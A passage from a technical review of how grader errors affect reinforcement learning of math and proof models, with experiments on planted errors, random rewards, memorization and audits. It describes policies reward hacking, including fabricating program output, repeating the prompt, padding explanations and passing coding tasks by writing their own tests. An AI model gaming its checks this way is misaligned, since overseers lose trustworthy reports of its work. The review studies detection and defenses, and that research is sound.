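| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct solutions at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong solutions at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
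| Rejects correct solutions that contain `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any solution that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any solution that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The starting figures understate the policies' initial ability. With less random sampling, the untrained Qwen model already solved 53.3% of the problems. Much of the gain may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic.

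Three random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and two variants of the training algorithm, with small exceptions.

### Errors that delay learning

Egashira and colleagues say random errors delay learning but lead to a similar final result. Qwen's results fit that description, but OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the grader rejected half of its correct solutions. This may be explained by the formula for the surviving share of the signal. For a policy that solves 90% of problems, these random rejections leave about 30% of the signal in large groups, while accepting half of the wrong solutions leaves 69%. Qwen's results were in the opposite order, with rejections doing less harm than acceptances, but they differed by only 2 points.

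Rejecting a common format did little lasting harm. Policies trained without grading errors often use `\[`, the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. When the grader rejected correct solutions containing it, policies first stopped using it and then learned as usual.

In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every solution that a language-detection program classified as English, which at first included nearly all correct solutions. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the program misclassify its solutions. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than with the format rule. The exact grader checks only the number, so it counts a Chinese answer to an English question as a full success, although a user might not consider it one.

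Both policies escaped because the grader still accepted the correct answer in another form. Some checkers, such as one that cannot parse intervals, accept no other form.

### Near misses and rewarded words

With a tolerance of 10%, the grader accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 when the correct answer is 79.637. By about step 50, nearly all the policies' wrong answers fell inside the tolerance. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost no reward differences to learn from and learning stalled. Accuracy did not collapse, because getting close to the answer doesn't conflict with getting it exactly right.

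A model that can already estimate well has less to gain from a reward that accepts approximate answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, fell during training at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%, where it reached a plateau. On these sums, a 0.01% tolerance lets a policy get the last decimal places wrong. The SymPy cascade in Xin's audit accepts 10,001 for 10,000 because it uses the same tolerance.

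The two word rules show why counting errors is not enough. Both accept any solution containing the chosen word, but they affected the policies' solutions differently. Policies trained with the "Certainly" rule began with "Certainly!" and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Policies trained with the "python" rule wrote code they could not run and made up its output, in one example giving about −33.05 for the sum whose answer is 79.637.

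The Qwen policy rewarded for "Certainly" still solved 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after training without errors. It had become less reliable but had kept most of its ability. The "python" policy solved only 4.0% of problems in 16 attempts.

### Conditional advantage

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measure how well a feature of the solutions goes with being correct. They call this the feature's conditional advantage:

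C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the solutions y in S_t

S_t is the set of solutions that contain feature *t*, and A*(y) is the advantage that solution *y* would have under the exact grader. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct. Its advantage is +1.73, and each wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58. If a phrase appears in the correct rollout and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +0.58. If the phrase appears only in two wrong rollouts, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

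The team then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase. The grader accepted any solution containing that phrase. Before training, they measured how often the model used each phrase and the phrase's conditional advantage. They published four examples.

| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of solutions before training | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
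| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

The phrases in the first two rows belong to normal worked solutions. Rewarding them usefully encourages the policy to show its work, but once every solution contains the rewarded phrase, the policy receives full reward whether or not its answer is correct, and accuracy levels off. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt. The policy trained on it learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and accuracy collapsed.

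The phrase "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but did no harm. It was less than half as common at the start, and the policy apparently learned to solve the problems before the phrase could spread. Most correct solutions did not contain it, so it became rarer.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a simple example of why the starting frequency matters. Imagine a problem with three possible responses: a correct one with probability p_G, a wrong one that the grader accepts with probability p_H, and one that it rejects. If the policy learns in tiny steps,

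rate of change of log(p_H / p_G) = (1 − p_G − p_H) × (p_H − p_G)

The more common of the two accepted responses gains on the other until the grader accepts everything the model writes. A real model does not follow this exactly. "Reason step by" started out slightly less common than correct answers but still took over, perhaps because copying a prompt is so easy to learn.

Gupta and Joshi summarize the phrase experiments by saying that the drop in accuracy follows a phrase's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. The four examples do not fit that rule, because "To the result" has the highest product but only the second-worst outcome. It is safer to treat conditional advantage and initial frequency as separate warning signs.

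The experiments also covered only phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's solutions, so even a "rare" phrase appeared in about one in twenty. The meaningless outputs that fooled Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader may have started out much rarer. A grading error has no effect if its trigger never appears, as with "python", which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote during training. The initial frequency of an exploit also doesn't reliably predict how soon it becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that in programming tasks, a policy that exploited an error more often at the start could take longer to do so in most of its solutions.

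The planted errors are also unusually consistent, because the grader always rewards the trigger. When the grader accepted wrong solutions containing "python" only half the time, they earned 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for every correct solution. The policies then stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. When the grader accepted such wrong solutions 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

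### Why a one-sided tolerance did more harm

The team also halved the tolerance by accepting near misses only above or only below the correct answer. This grader accepts fewer wrong answers at the start, so it has a higher J, but it led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo.

Suppose the correct answer is 100. A two-sided tolerance of 10% accepts answers from 90 to 110. A policy that cannot calculate exactly should aim for the middle of that range, which is 100, so the flawed reward and the true reward favor the same target. If the grader accepts only answers from 100 to 110, an estimate slightly below 100 earns nothing. The safest target is then 105, and training pushes the policy away from the correct answer. Egashira and colleagues likewise suggest that the one-sided rule teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

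### An exact grader every 10 or every 2 steps

If an exact grader costs too much to run all the time, a designer could use it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tried this by replacing the flawed grader with the exact one at regular intervals.

With the errors that had caused plateaus, using the exact grader at every tenth step mostly kept accuracy rising, though more slowly than without grading errors. With "python", the policy still collapsed at that interval, slightly later than before. Using the exact grader at every second step prevented the collapse but required exact grades for half of all rollouts.

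In most cases the policy kept the trigger but learned to include it in correct solutions, which both graders accepted. Because the flawed grader then accepted every rollout, it caused no updates, and the policy learned only from the steps with exact grades. This works as long as the trigger and correct reasoning can appear together, which is easier with "Certainly" than with invented program output.

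### What a training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin prove that looking for signs of accepted errors in the training data cannot, in general, replace an exact grader. They assume a fixed grader that accepts every correct solution and some wrong ones, and a complete record of the prompts, solutions, rewards and updates.

The proof compares two possible worlds, one where every solution the grader accepts is correct and one where some accepted solutions are wrong. Training starts in both worlds from the same model, with the same random choices. The policy writes the same first solutions, the grader gives them the same rewards, and the training program makes the same update, so the next solutions are the same too. Because true correctness does not affect any of these steps, the two records are identical, and no method that uses only the record can tell which world it comes from.

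Therefore, no such method can be guaranteed to identify which accepted solutions are wrong, or to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct solutions rarer. Moya and colleagues stress that a method could still succeed on a particular task. Someone who knows what a sum is can see that repeating the prompt does not answer it, but that knowledge comes from outside the record.

Audits, in which a reliable grader checks accepted solutions, can supply the missing information. Moya and colleagues use the audit results to compute a correction that pushes the policy away from accepted errors. Before applying it, they remove any part that would change how fast the total acceptance rate grows. Because the ordinary grader accepts all correct solutions, any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors must then go to correct solutions.

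The correction makes accepted errors rarer and correct solutions more common if

λ‖P∇p_H‖² > ∇p_H · g

Here *g* is the direction of the ordinary update, and ∇p_H is the direction that increases accepted errors fastest. *P* removes the part of ∇p_H that lies along *g*, and λ is the strength of the correction. The left side is how fast the correction reduces accepted errors, and the right side is how fast ordinary training increases them. The theorem also assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy can produce. Partial audits can still work if they push the policy in roughly the same direction as full audits would.

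In a test, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of solutions, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the team audited every accepted solution, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. This is an easy case because the audits were always right and the model had only one obvious trick to learn.

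### Which solutions to audit

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested partial audits on policies that had already learned to cheat. In one task, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote programs and could pass by supplying its own tests. At the start, about a quarter of its solutions passed this way. The team then trained the model for another 40 steps, auditing about a third of the accepted solutions.

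The reward for a caught error turned out to matter a lot. Suppose a group contains eight wrong solutions and the grader accepts one. That solution gets an advantage of +2.65. If an audit changes its reward from 1 to 0, all eight rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the policy. If the audit changes the reward to −1, the advantage becomes −2.65 and the policy learns to avoid the error. Li and colleagues use this kind of penalty, which places a caught error as far below an ordinary failure as a success is above it.

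The team also audits the groups with the fewest accepted solutions first, because an accepted error gets the largest advantage when few others in its group pass. With this order and the penalty, cheating fell to almost zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty but randomly chosen groups, 36% to 52% of solutions still involved cheating at the end, compared with 53% without audits. In a separate comparison, the team audited the eight groups with the fewest accepted solutions at each step. Cheating remained at 46% when caught errors were scored as ordinary failures, but fell to 0.04% with the stronger penalty.

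These failures of random audits do not contradict Moya and colleagues' result with a random quarter, because random audits can work if the correction for each caught error is large enough to make up for the errors they miss. Li and colleagues tried this on Countdown-Code, in which a 3-billion-parameter policy combines given numbers to reach a target and can cheat by changing the target. Cheating nearly disappeared, but the large, irregular penalties made the updates noisier. The policy ended 6 to 12 points less accurate than it did with audits of the groups with the fewest accepted solutions.

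### Auditing the grader before training

All these corrections need a reliable grader during training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) instead tested graders before training, on texts of known quality. Their non-mathematical task required a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program could work out exactly which facts had decided the outcome.

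The audit measures selection error, which is how often the grader prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half an error. It also measures the sign of the grader's average error, which shows whether the grader scores explanations too high or too low on average. The policy's true score was 0.731 before training and averaged 0.871 after training with the exact grader.

| Grader | Selection error | True score after training | What happened |
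|---|---|---|---|
| Checks whether the cited facts are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 | The policy padded its explanations with irrelevant facts |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 | All rewards in a group were equal in 137 of 150 steps |
| Misreads 15% of facts at random | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 | Noise weakened the signal |
| Confuses some similar facts | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 | Little or no harm |

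The padding grader scored explanations too high, and the noisy one scored them too low. The two measures distinguished these four outcomes when combined with a short trial run to see how often all the rewards in a group were equal. The general pattern held when the team repeated the experiment with other software and another model, but the size of the damage changed. The padding grader did 0.218 points of damage on the original setup but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten later runs. The team fitted its formula for the damage after seeing the original results, so only the later runs tested its predictions.

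Arunkumar and colleagues present the audit as an answer to Egashira and colleagues, who found that error rates alone did not predict the outcome. But the audit probably would not have distinguished the "Certainly" grader from the "python" grader. Both accept every correct solution, so they can tie a wrong solution with a correct one but never score it higher. If the two words are equally common in the wrong test solutions, both graders have the same selection error with the same sign, yet one leads to 64.3% accuracy and the other to 0.6%. Telling the graders apart requires solutions from the policy itself, which show what kind of work usually goes with each word.

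*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* does use such solutions. It sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the ordinary tests but failed a much larger set. The counts closely matched where wrong programs earned rewards during training (a rank correlation of 0.80), but they did not predict harm. The ordinary tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, yet accuracy on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower than after training with the larger set. One likely reason is that a wrong program usually passes the tests for only one task, whereas "python" worked on every sum.

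### Error rates across 58 studies

This contrast fits the main conclusion of Gupta and Joshi's review, that the kind of error a grader makes matters more than the error rate. Random errors mainly cause delays, whereas false positives that a policy can learn to trigger may lead to a plateau or a collapse. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger either lower accuracy gradually or have little effect. The rate still matters among errors of the same kind. The review uses the distinction between kinds of error to explain why some studies found imperfect graders good enough while others found noisy data destructive. The first group flipped rewards at random, and the second used wrong answers that the model itself tended to give.

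The evidence is limited, despite the number of studies. In their review, Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues' experiments and applied it to the other studies, most of which were not designed to test it. Several central results each come from a single training run or a single pairing of policy and grader. Only seven studies tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Because the studies also differ in their models, training budgets and standards of correctness, Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of the effects and do not estimate how much a particular kind of error reduces accuracy.

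## Qwen models that improve under random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the math-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-7B on grades decided by coin toss, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Such grades have a J of 0, so a policy should learn nothing from them. Researchers still disagree about why the score rose. The answer matters to anyone who judges a grader by how much a policy improves when trained with it.

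### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues used GRPO on DeepScaleR problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and no penalty for drift. Only the reward differed between runs.

| Reward | A solution earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Its answer matches the reference answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Its answer matches the most common of 64 answers by the untrained model | +27.1 |
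| Wrong answer | Its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss favors it | +21.4 |
| Format | It has something in a box | +13.8 |

Random rewards raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 70.8%. The probability of a reward mattered little, and the policy reached a similar score even when that probability was only 0.1% per rollout. At 0.1%, about 98% of groups earn no reward, so roughly one problem in each batch of 64 produces an update. When the probability was zero, the score did not change.

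Zhu and Kang found that some of the supposedly wrong answers used in the wrong-answer run were correct, which makes the improvement in that run less surprising. Errors in the answer key cannot explain the improvement under random rewards.

The effect was much weaker on new problems. On AIME 2024, rewarding correct answers raised the score by 15.3 points, and the format, wrong-answer and random rewards each raised it by about 10. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the model's training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and 4.5 points is little more than one of the exam's 30 questions.

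Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the random, wrong-answer and format rewards, and the OLMo2 models gained substantially only from the reward for correct answers. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly from all four non-random rewards.

### A prompt that works almost as well

The starting score of 49.4% understates what the model could do before it was trained with random rewards. Shao and colleagues got 63.2% by using the prompt from another project, and 68.8% by adding a paragraph of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text to each problem. The second result is within 2 points of the score after random rewards. Other irrelevant prompts did not always help.

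Better formatting explains only a small part of the 19-point rise in accuracy. The program could read 78.9% of the answers with the default prompt and 84.1% with the placeholder text, a difference of about 5 points.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a similar problem with the chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. The Qwen base models scored much better without the template. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from adapting to it, which brought the model back to roughly its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardized evaluations of the same models to expose such discrepancies.

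### Solutions written as Python programs

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%.

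If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had each stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. A direct count gives a fairly similar share. Averaged over the rewards that changed the model's approach, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which it switched from ordinary language to code.

To test whether code causes the improvement, Shao and colleagues made each solution begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6 and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's by 19.4. Rewarding any solution that contained the word "python" also raised the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores, but the same reward destroyed two other models' accuracy in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task. This difference fits Egashira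 and colleagues' idea of conditional advantage, since code usually accompanied right answers in Qwen2.5-Math but made-up results in the models they trained.

Code explains only part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only solutions without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. Rewarding solutions that avoided excessive repetition also helped, so training can evidently bring out several useful habits.

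### How clipping could strengthen habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the shift toward code under random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy.

In these runs, the training program made eight updates from each batch. Before each update, it compared every token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the batch. With the usual limit of 20%, a rollout with a positive advantage stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by more than 20%, and a rollout with a negative advantage stops pushing it down once it has fallen by more than 20%.

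With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while it stays between these limits. Clipping removes upward pushes above the upper limit and downward pushes below the lower one, so the remaining pushes bring the probability back towards its old value on average.

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
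| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

No probability can exceed 1, so the token in the first row can never reach its upper limit. Clipping may push its probability up but never down, as with any token that starts above about 0.83. Clipping pushes an unlikely token back down after a tiny rise in its probability. Over many batches, the policy should therefore do more of what it already tends to do. In Qwen2.5-Math, that includes writing code, which happens to improve accuracy. The same bias would not improve accuracy in a model whose usual behavior is less useful.

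### Runs without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested this by turning clipping off. The average probability of the policy's tokens then stayed nearly flat and accuracy did not improve reliably, whereas both rose with clipping on.

Clipping, the limit on policy updates, was turned off in three ways. Two of them allowed only one update per batch, so those runs made an eighth as many updates and might have needed more time. The third deleted the limit from the loss formula and kept the number of updates the same. Its results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy.

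Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems and learning rate, but used a prompt that asked for a boxed answer. Unlike in the original experiment, runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes, and conclude that clipping is too weak for the policy to learn from. This argument is less convincing than the runs. The ratio measures only size, but with random rewards the ordinary part points in a different direction each time. The sum of *n* random pushes grows roughly with √*n*, while the sum of *n* pushes in one direction grows with *n*. Steady pushes 17 times smaller would match the total of the random ones after 17²,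 or 289, updates, which is fewer than 40 batches at eight updates each.

Still, both teams saw unclipped runs improve, so clipping isn't necessary for improvement. It seems to make the policy's outputs less varied. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this effect under random rewards in a broad range of model families and treats it as the cause of the gains. But Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose in some runs as outputs became more varied, and fell in others as outputs became less varied.

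Random rewards also do not always help Qwen. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gain, but they used a fifth of the learning rate and different training problems, and they limited solutions to 1,024 tokens.

### Test problems the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues argue that the model had memorized much of the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

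| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.60% | 21.20% | 3.80% |
| AMC | 42.17% | 33.73% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 13.33% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks how many such *n* make 2^24 a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly, against 2.4% for Llama. A model could hardly do this without having seen the problems before. The zeros for AIME 2025 are also consistent with the small gains there.

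Memorization and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues accept the clipping argument but think clipping strengthens memorized answers, not the use of code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

To rule out memory, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each kind. The exact answers have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be earned. For an answer *a* and reference answer *b*, they used

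r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the reference answer is 50 and the policy answers 49.5, the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.005 = 0.745.

With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced unstable training and at most small gains, which faded on the 10-step problems. Reversed rewards made performance collapse.

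This shows that random rewards don't improve long arithmetic, but not that memorization caused the gains on MATH-500. Long sums with fractions are not only new but also a different kind of problem from competition questions, and a habit that helps with algebra may be useless for them. A fairer test would use new problems of the same kind as the old ones. In a similar test, Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when the numbers in familiar problems changed. It could not have done this by recalling stored answers, though it may still have memorized the method.

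### Stronger models and easier problems

Chen and colleagues think that the gains depend on how strong the model is relative to the difficulty of its training problems. They repeated the random-reward training with several models, and the results mostly fit. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When trained on harder problems from past AIME exams instead of the DeepScaleR problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated in accuracy without improving much, while the Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ still gained early in training.

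QwQ and the distilled Llama are weaker evidence against memorization than they seem. QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Chen and colleagues describe Llama as uncontaminated in one passage, but elsewhere write that their distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

Their mathematical argument has a bigger gap. Suppose *c* of a problem's *G* rollouts are correct. Correct grading would give them a total reward, measured from the group average, of c(G − c)/G. Random grading loses some of this amount, and the loss has

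mean = c(G − c)/G and variance = c(G − c)/(4G)

With 16 rollouts, the mean loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct, so a strong model loses less and its training is steadier. But for any number of correct rollouts *c*, the mean loss equals the whole amount that correct grading would have given, which leaves an average of zero. The formula therefore explains why random grades disturb a strong model less, but not why they improve it. It also gives the same mean loss for 2 correct rollouts as for 14, so by this measure a very weak model's training should be just as steady.

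A newer experiment suggests that memorized training problems and the Qwen family are less essential to the effect than they seemed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an early version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a math problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on random tokens without the instruction produced a sharply different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The models had no problems to solve and no informative grades, so the training must have brought out an ability they already had. An instruction about how to present the answer may have been enough to trigger this.

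Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as an open question. Clipping, memorization and strength may all contribute, to degrees that vary with the model and the prompt. Whatever the mix, the improvement comes from what the model learned before reinforcement learning, since random grades carry no information about which answers are correct.

### Controls for grader experiments

A rise on an old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a grader works. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. Comparing two graders is safer, because the policies trained with them can both make the same easy gains. The 14-point rise that Huang and colleagues got from Math-Verify with Qwen2.5-7B may include improvement that almost any reward would have produced, but their hybrid grader's 2.3-point lead is less affected by this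 problem.

Because Qwen models improve even under random rewards, differences between graders are harder to detect. If training with a perfect grader and training with random rewards produce MATH-500 scores 7.7 points apart, the scores from two reasonable graders will probably differ by much less, and sampling error could hide the difference.

The problem affects much of the field, since nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend several controls, and the final version of *Spurious Rewards* (ICML 2026) also calls for runs with uninformative rewards. Running all of these controls along with the prompt experiments would be fairly demanding.

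| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| A run with random rewards and one with format rewards | Gains that need no information about correctness |
| The untrained model tested with several prompts | A low starting score caused by the prompt or template |
| A second model family | Habits peculiar to one family, such as Qwen2.5-Math's use of code |
| Test problems newer than the model | Memorized problems and answers |
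| Shortened test problems for the model to complete | Memorization that publication dates do not reveal |
| Several random seeds per reward | A lucky or unlucky run |

The seeds matter most for the random-reward run, because some of Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs improved to about 70% on MATH-500 while others with the same settings failed. Depending on whether it succeeded or failed, a single run would make random rewards look useful or make the real grader look better than it is.

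These controls take a lot of compute. A single run by Shao and colleagues took about 24 hours on eight GPUs. Comparing two graders with a random and a format reward, on two model families with three seeds each, requires 24 such runs, or 24 days on the same machine. New test problems also end up in the training data of later models. Wu and colleagues found similar memorization in Qwen3, and AIME 2025 is a clean test only for models whose training data ended before the exam. Generated problems avoid this, but they are useful only if they resemble the mathematics that training is meant to improve.

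## QED-Nano: a 4B model trained on graded proofs

Much of mathematics consists of proofs, which an answer checker can't grade. A problem that begins "Prove that" already states its conclusion, so even a flawed proof ends with the correct statement. When a proof problem does ask for a value, guessing it is often much easier than proving it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. The model tried only functions of the form ax + b and gave g(x) = 5x as the only solution. The answer is right, but o3 never ruled out other kinds of function, so its solution would earn few points or none at an olympiad.

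Proofs can also be partly right, with gaps that range from a minor case to the main idea. Olympiad judges therefore grade them from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme that lists the points for each partial result. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used such schemes to compute the reward for a 4-billion-parameter model that writes olympiad proofs in ordinary language.

### A marking scheme and an invented proof

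The team collected about 5,000 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums and from national and international contests. Some of the reference solutions were faulty, so the team used a small OpenAI model to check for unclear problems, disputed solutions and large gaps, and removed whatever it flagged. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a marking scheme for each problem.

One problem defines a sequence by a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = d(aₙ) + c, where c is a fixed positive whole number and d(m) is the number of divisors of m. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats the same cycle. The table summarizes Gemini's scheme.

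| What the proof does | Points |
|---|---|
| States a bound such as d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1 | 1 |
| Uses it to show that each term is at most half the previous one plus a constant | 2 |
| Concludes that the sequence is bounded | 2 |
| Notes that some value must therefore occur twice | 1 |
| Explains that a repeated value starts a cycle, because each term determines the next | 1 |
| Claims that the sequence is bounded just because d(m) < m | No credit |
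| Proves that the sequence is bounded but never explains why a value must repeat | At most 5 in total |

Here is a short invented proof to grade:

> Every divisor of m except m itself is at most m/2, so d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1. Therefore aₙ₊₁ ≤ aₙ/2 + 1 + c. If aₙ ≤ 2c + 2, then aₙ₊₁ ≤ 2c + 2 as well. The first term is 1, so no term exceeds 2c + 2. A bounded sequence of whole numbers always ends in a cycle, so this one does too.

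The bound earns 1 point, the inequality for aₙ₊₁ earns 2, and the argument that no term exceeds 2c + 2 earns another 2. The proof's last sentence earns nothing because it is false. The decimal digits of √2, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 9 but never settle into a cycle. The missing argument is that only 2c + 2 values are possible, so one must occur twice, and that equal terms always have equal successors. The proof's grade is 5 out of 7.

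Partial credit lets GRPO learn from hard problems even when no proof is complete. If four proofs of the same problem get 5, 1, 1 and 1, the advantages are +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. If only full marks counted, all four would fail and there would be no update. But the incomplete proof gets the same advantage as a complete one would, because grades of 7, 1, 1 and 1 also give the first proof +1.73.

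### Choosing a grader

During training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b graded each of the policy's proofs using the problem and the marking scheme. Qu and colleagues chose it by comparing several graders and prompts. Since GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group, they subtracted each grader's average grade for a problem before measuring the grader's error.

Suppose a person gives four proofs 7, 1, 0 and 0, and a model gives them 6, 3, 2 and 1. Relative to their averages, the person's grades are +5, −1, −2 and −2, and the model's are +3, 0, −1 and −2. These differ by 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the average error is 1.0. Adding a point to each of the model's grades would not change this error.

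On 438 human-graded solutions, gpt-oss-20b's error ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 points, depending on the prompt. A second test used Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the standard for four solutions to each of 60 training problems. The error was 1.19 for gpt-oss-20b and 1.16 for the much larger gpt-oss-120b, so the team used the faster gpt-oss-20b.

Whether an error of about 1.2 is small depends on how much a person's grades vary across the proofs. In the example above, a grader that gave every proof the same grade would have an error of 2.5. If the person had given 1, 0, 0 and 0, that grader's error would be under 0.4. Qu and colleagues don't report this baseline, so their tests are better evidence that the small grader matches the larger one than that either is accurate.

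### What imitation and grading each added

The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model, and then trained it using GRPO with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They left out problems that the original model solved easily or never solved. They also trained the model to work in stages, continuing from another small model's summary of its previous attempt.

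The table gives the results on two sets of proof problems, graded by Gemini 3 Pro, and on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After graded training (QED-Nano) | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
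| QED-Nano with repeated refinement | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, the grader in training | 38.3% | 38.4% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, the model it imitated | 57.9% | 60.6% | 75.8% |

Imitation nearly doubled the score on IMO-ProofBench, while graded training added only half a point, less than the variation between attempts. On ProofBench, imitation added 13.8 points and graded training another 11.6. Graded training produced most of the gain on short answers, although it included no answer-only questions. QED-Nano writes better proofs than the model that graded it, which is possible because grading a proof with a marking scheme is easier than finding one.

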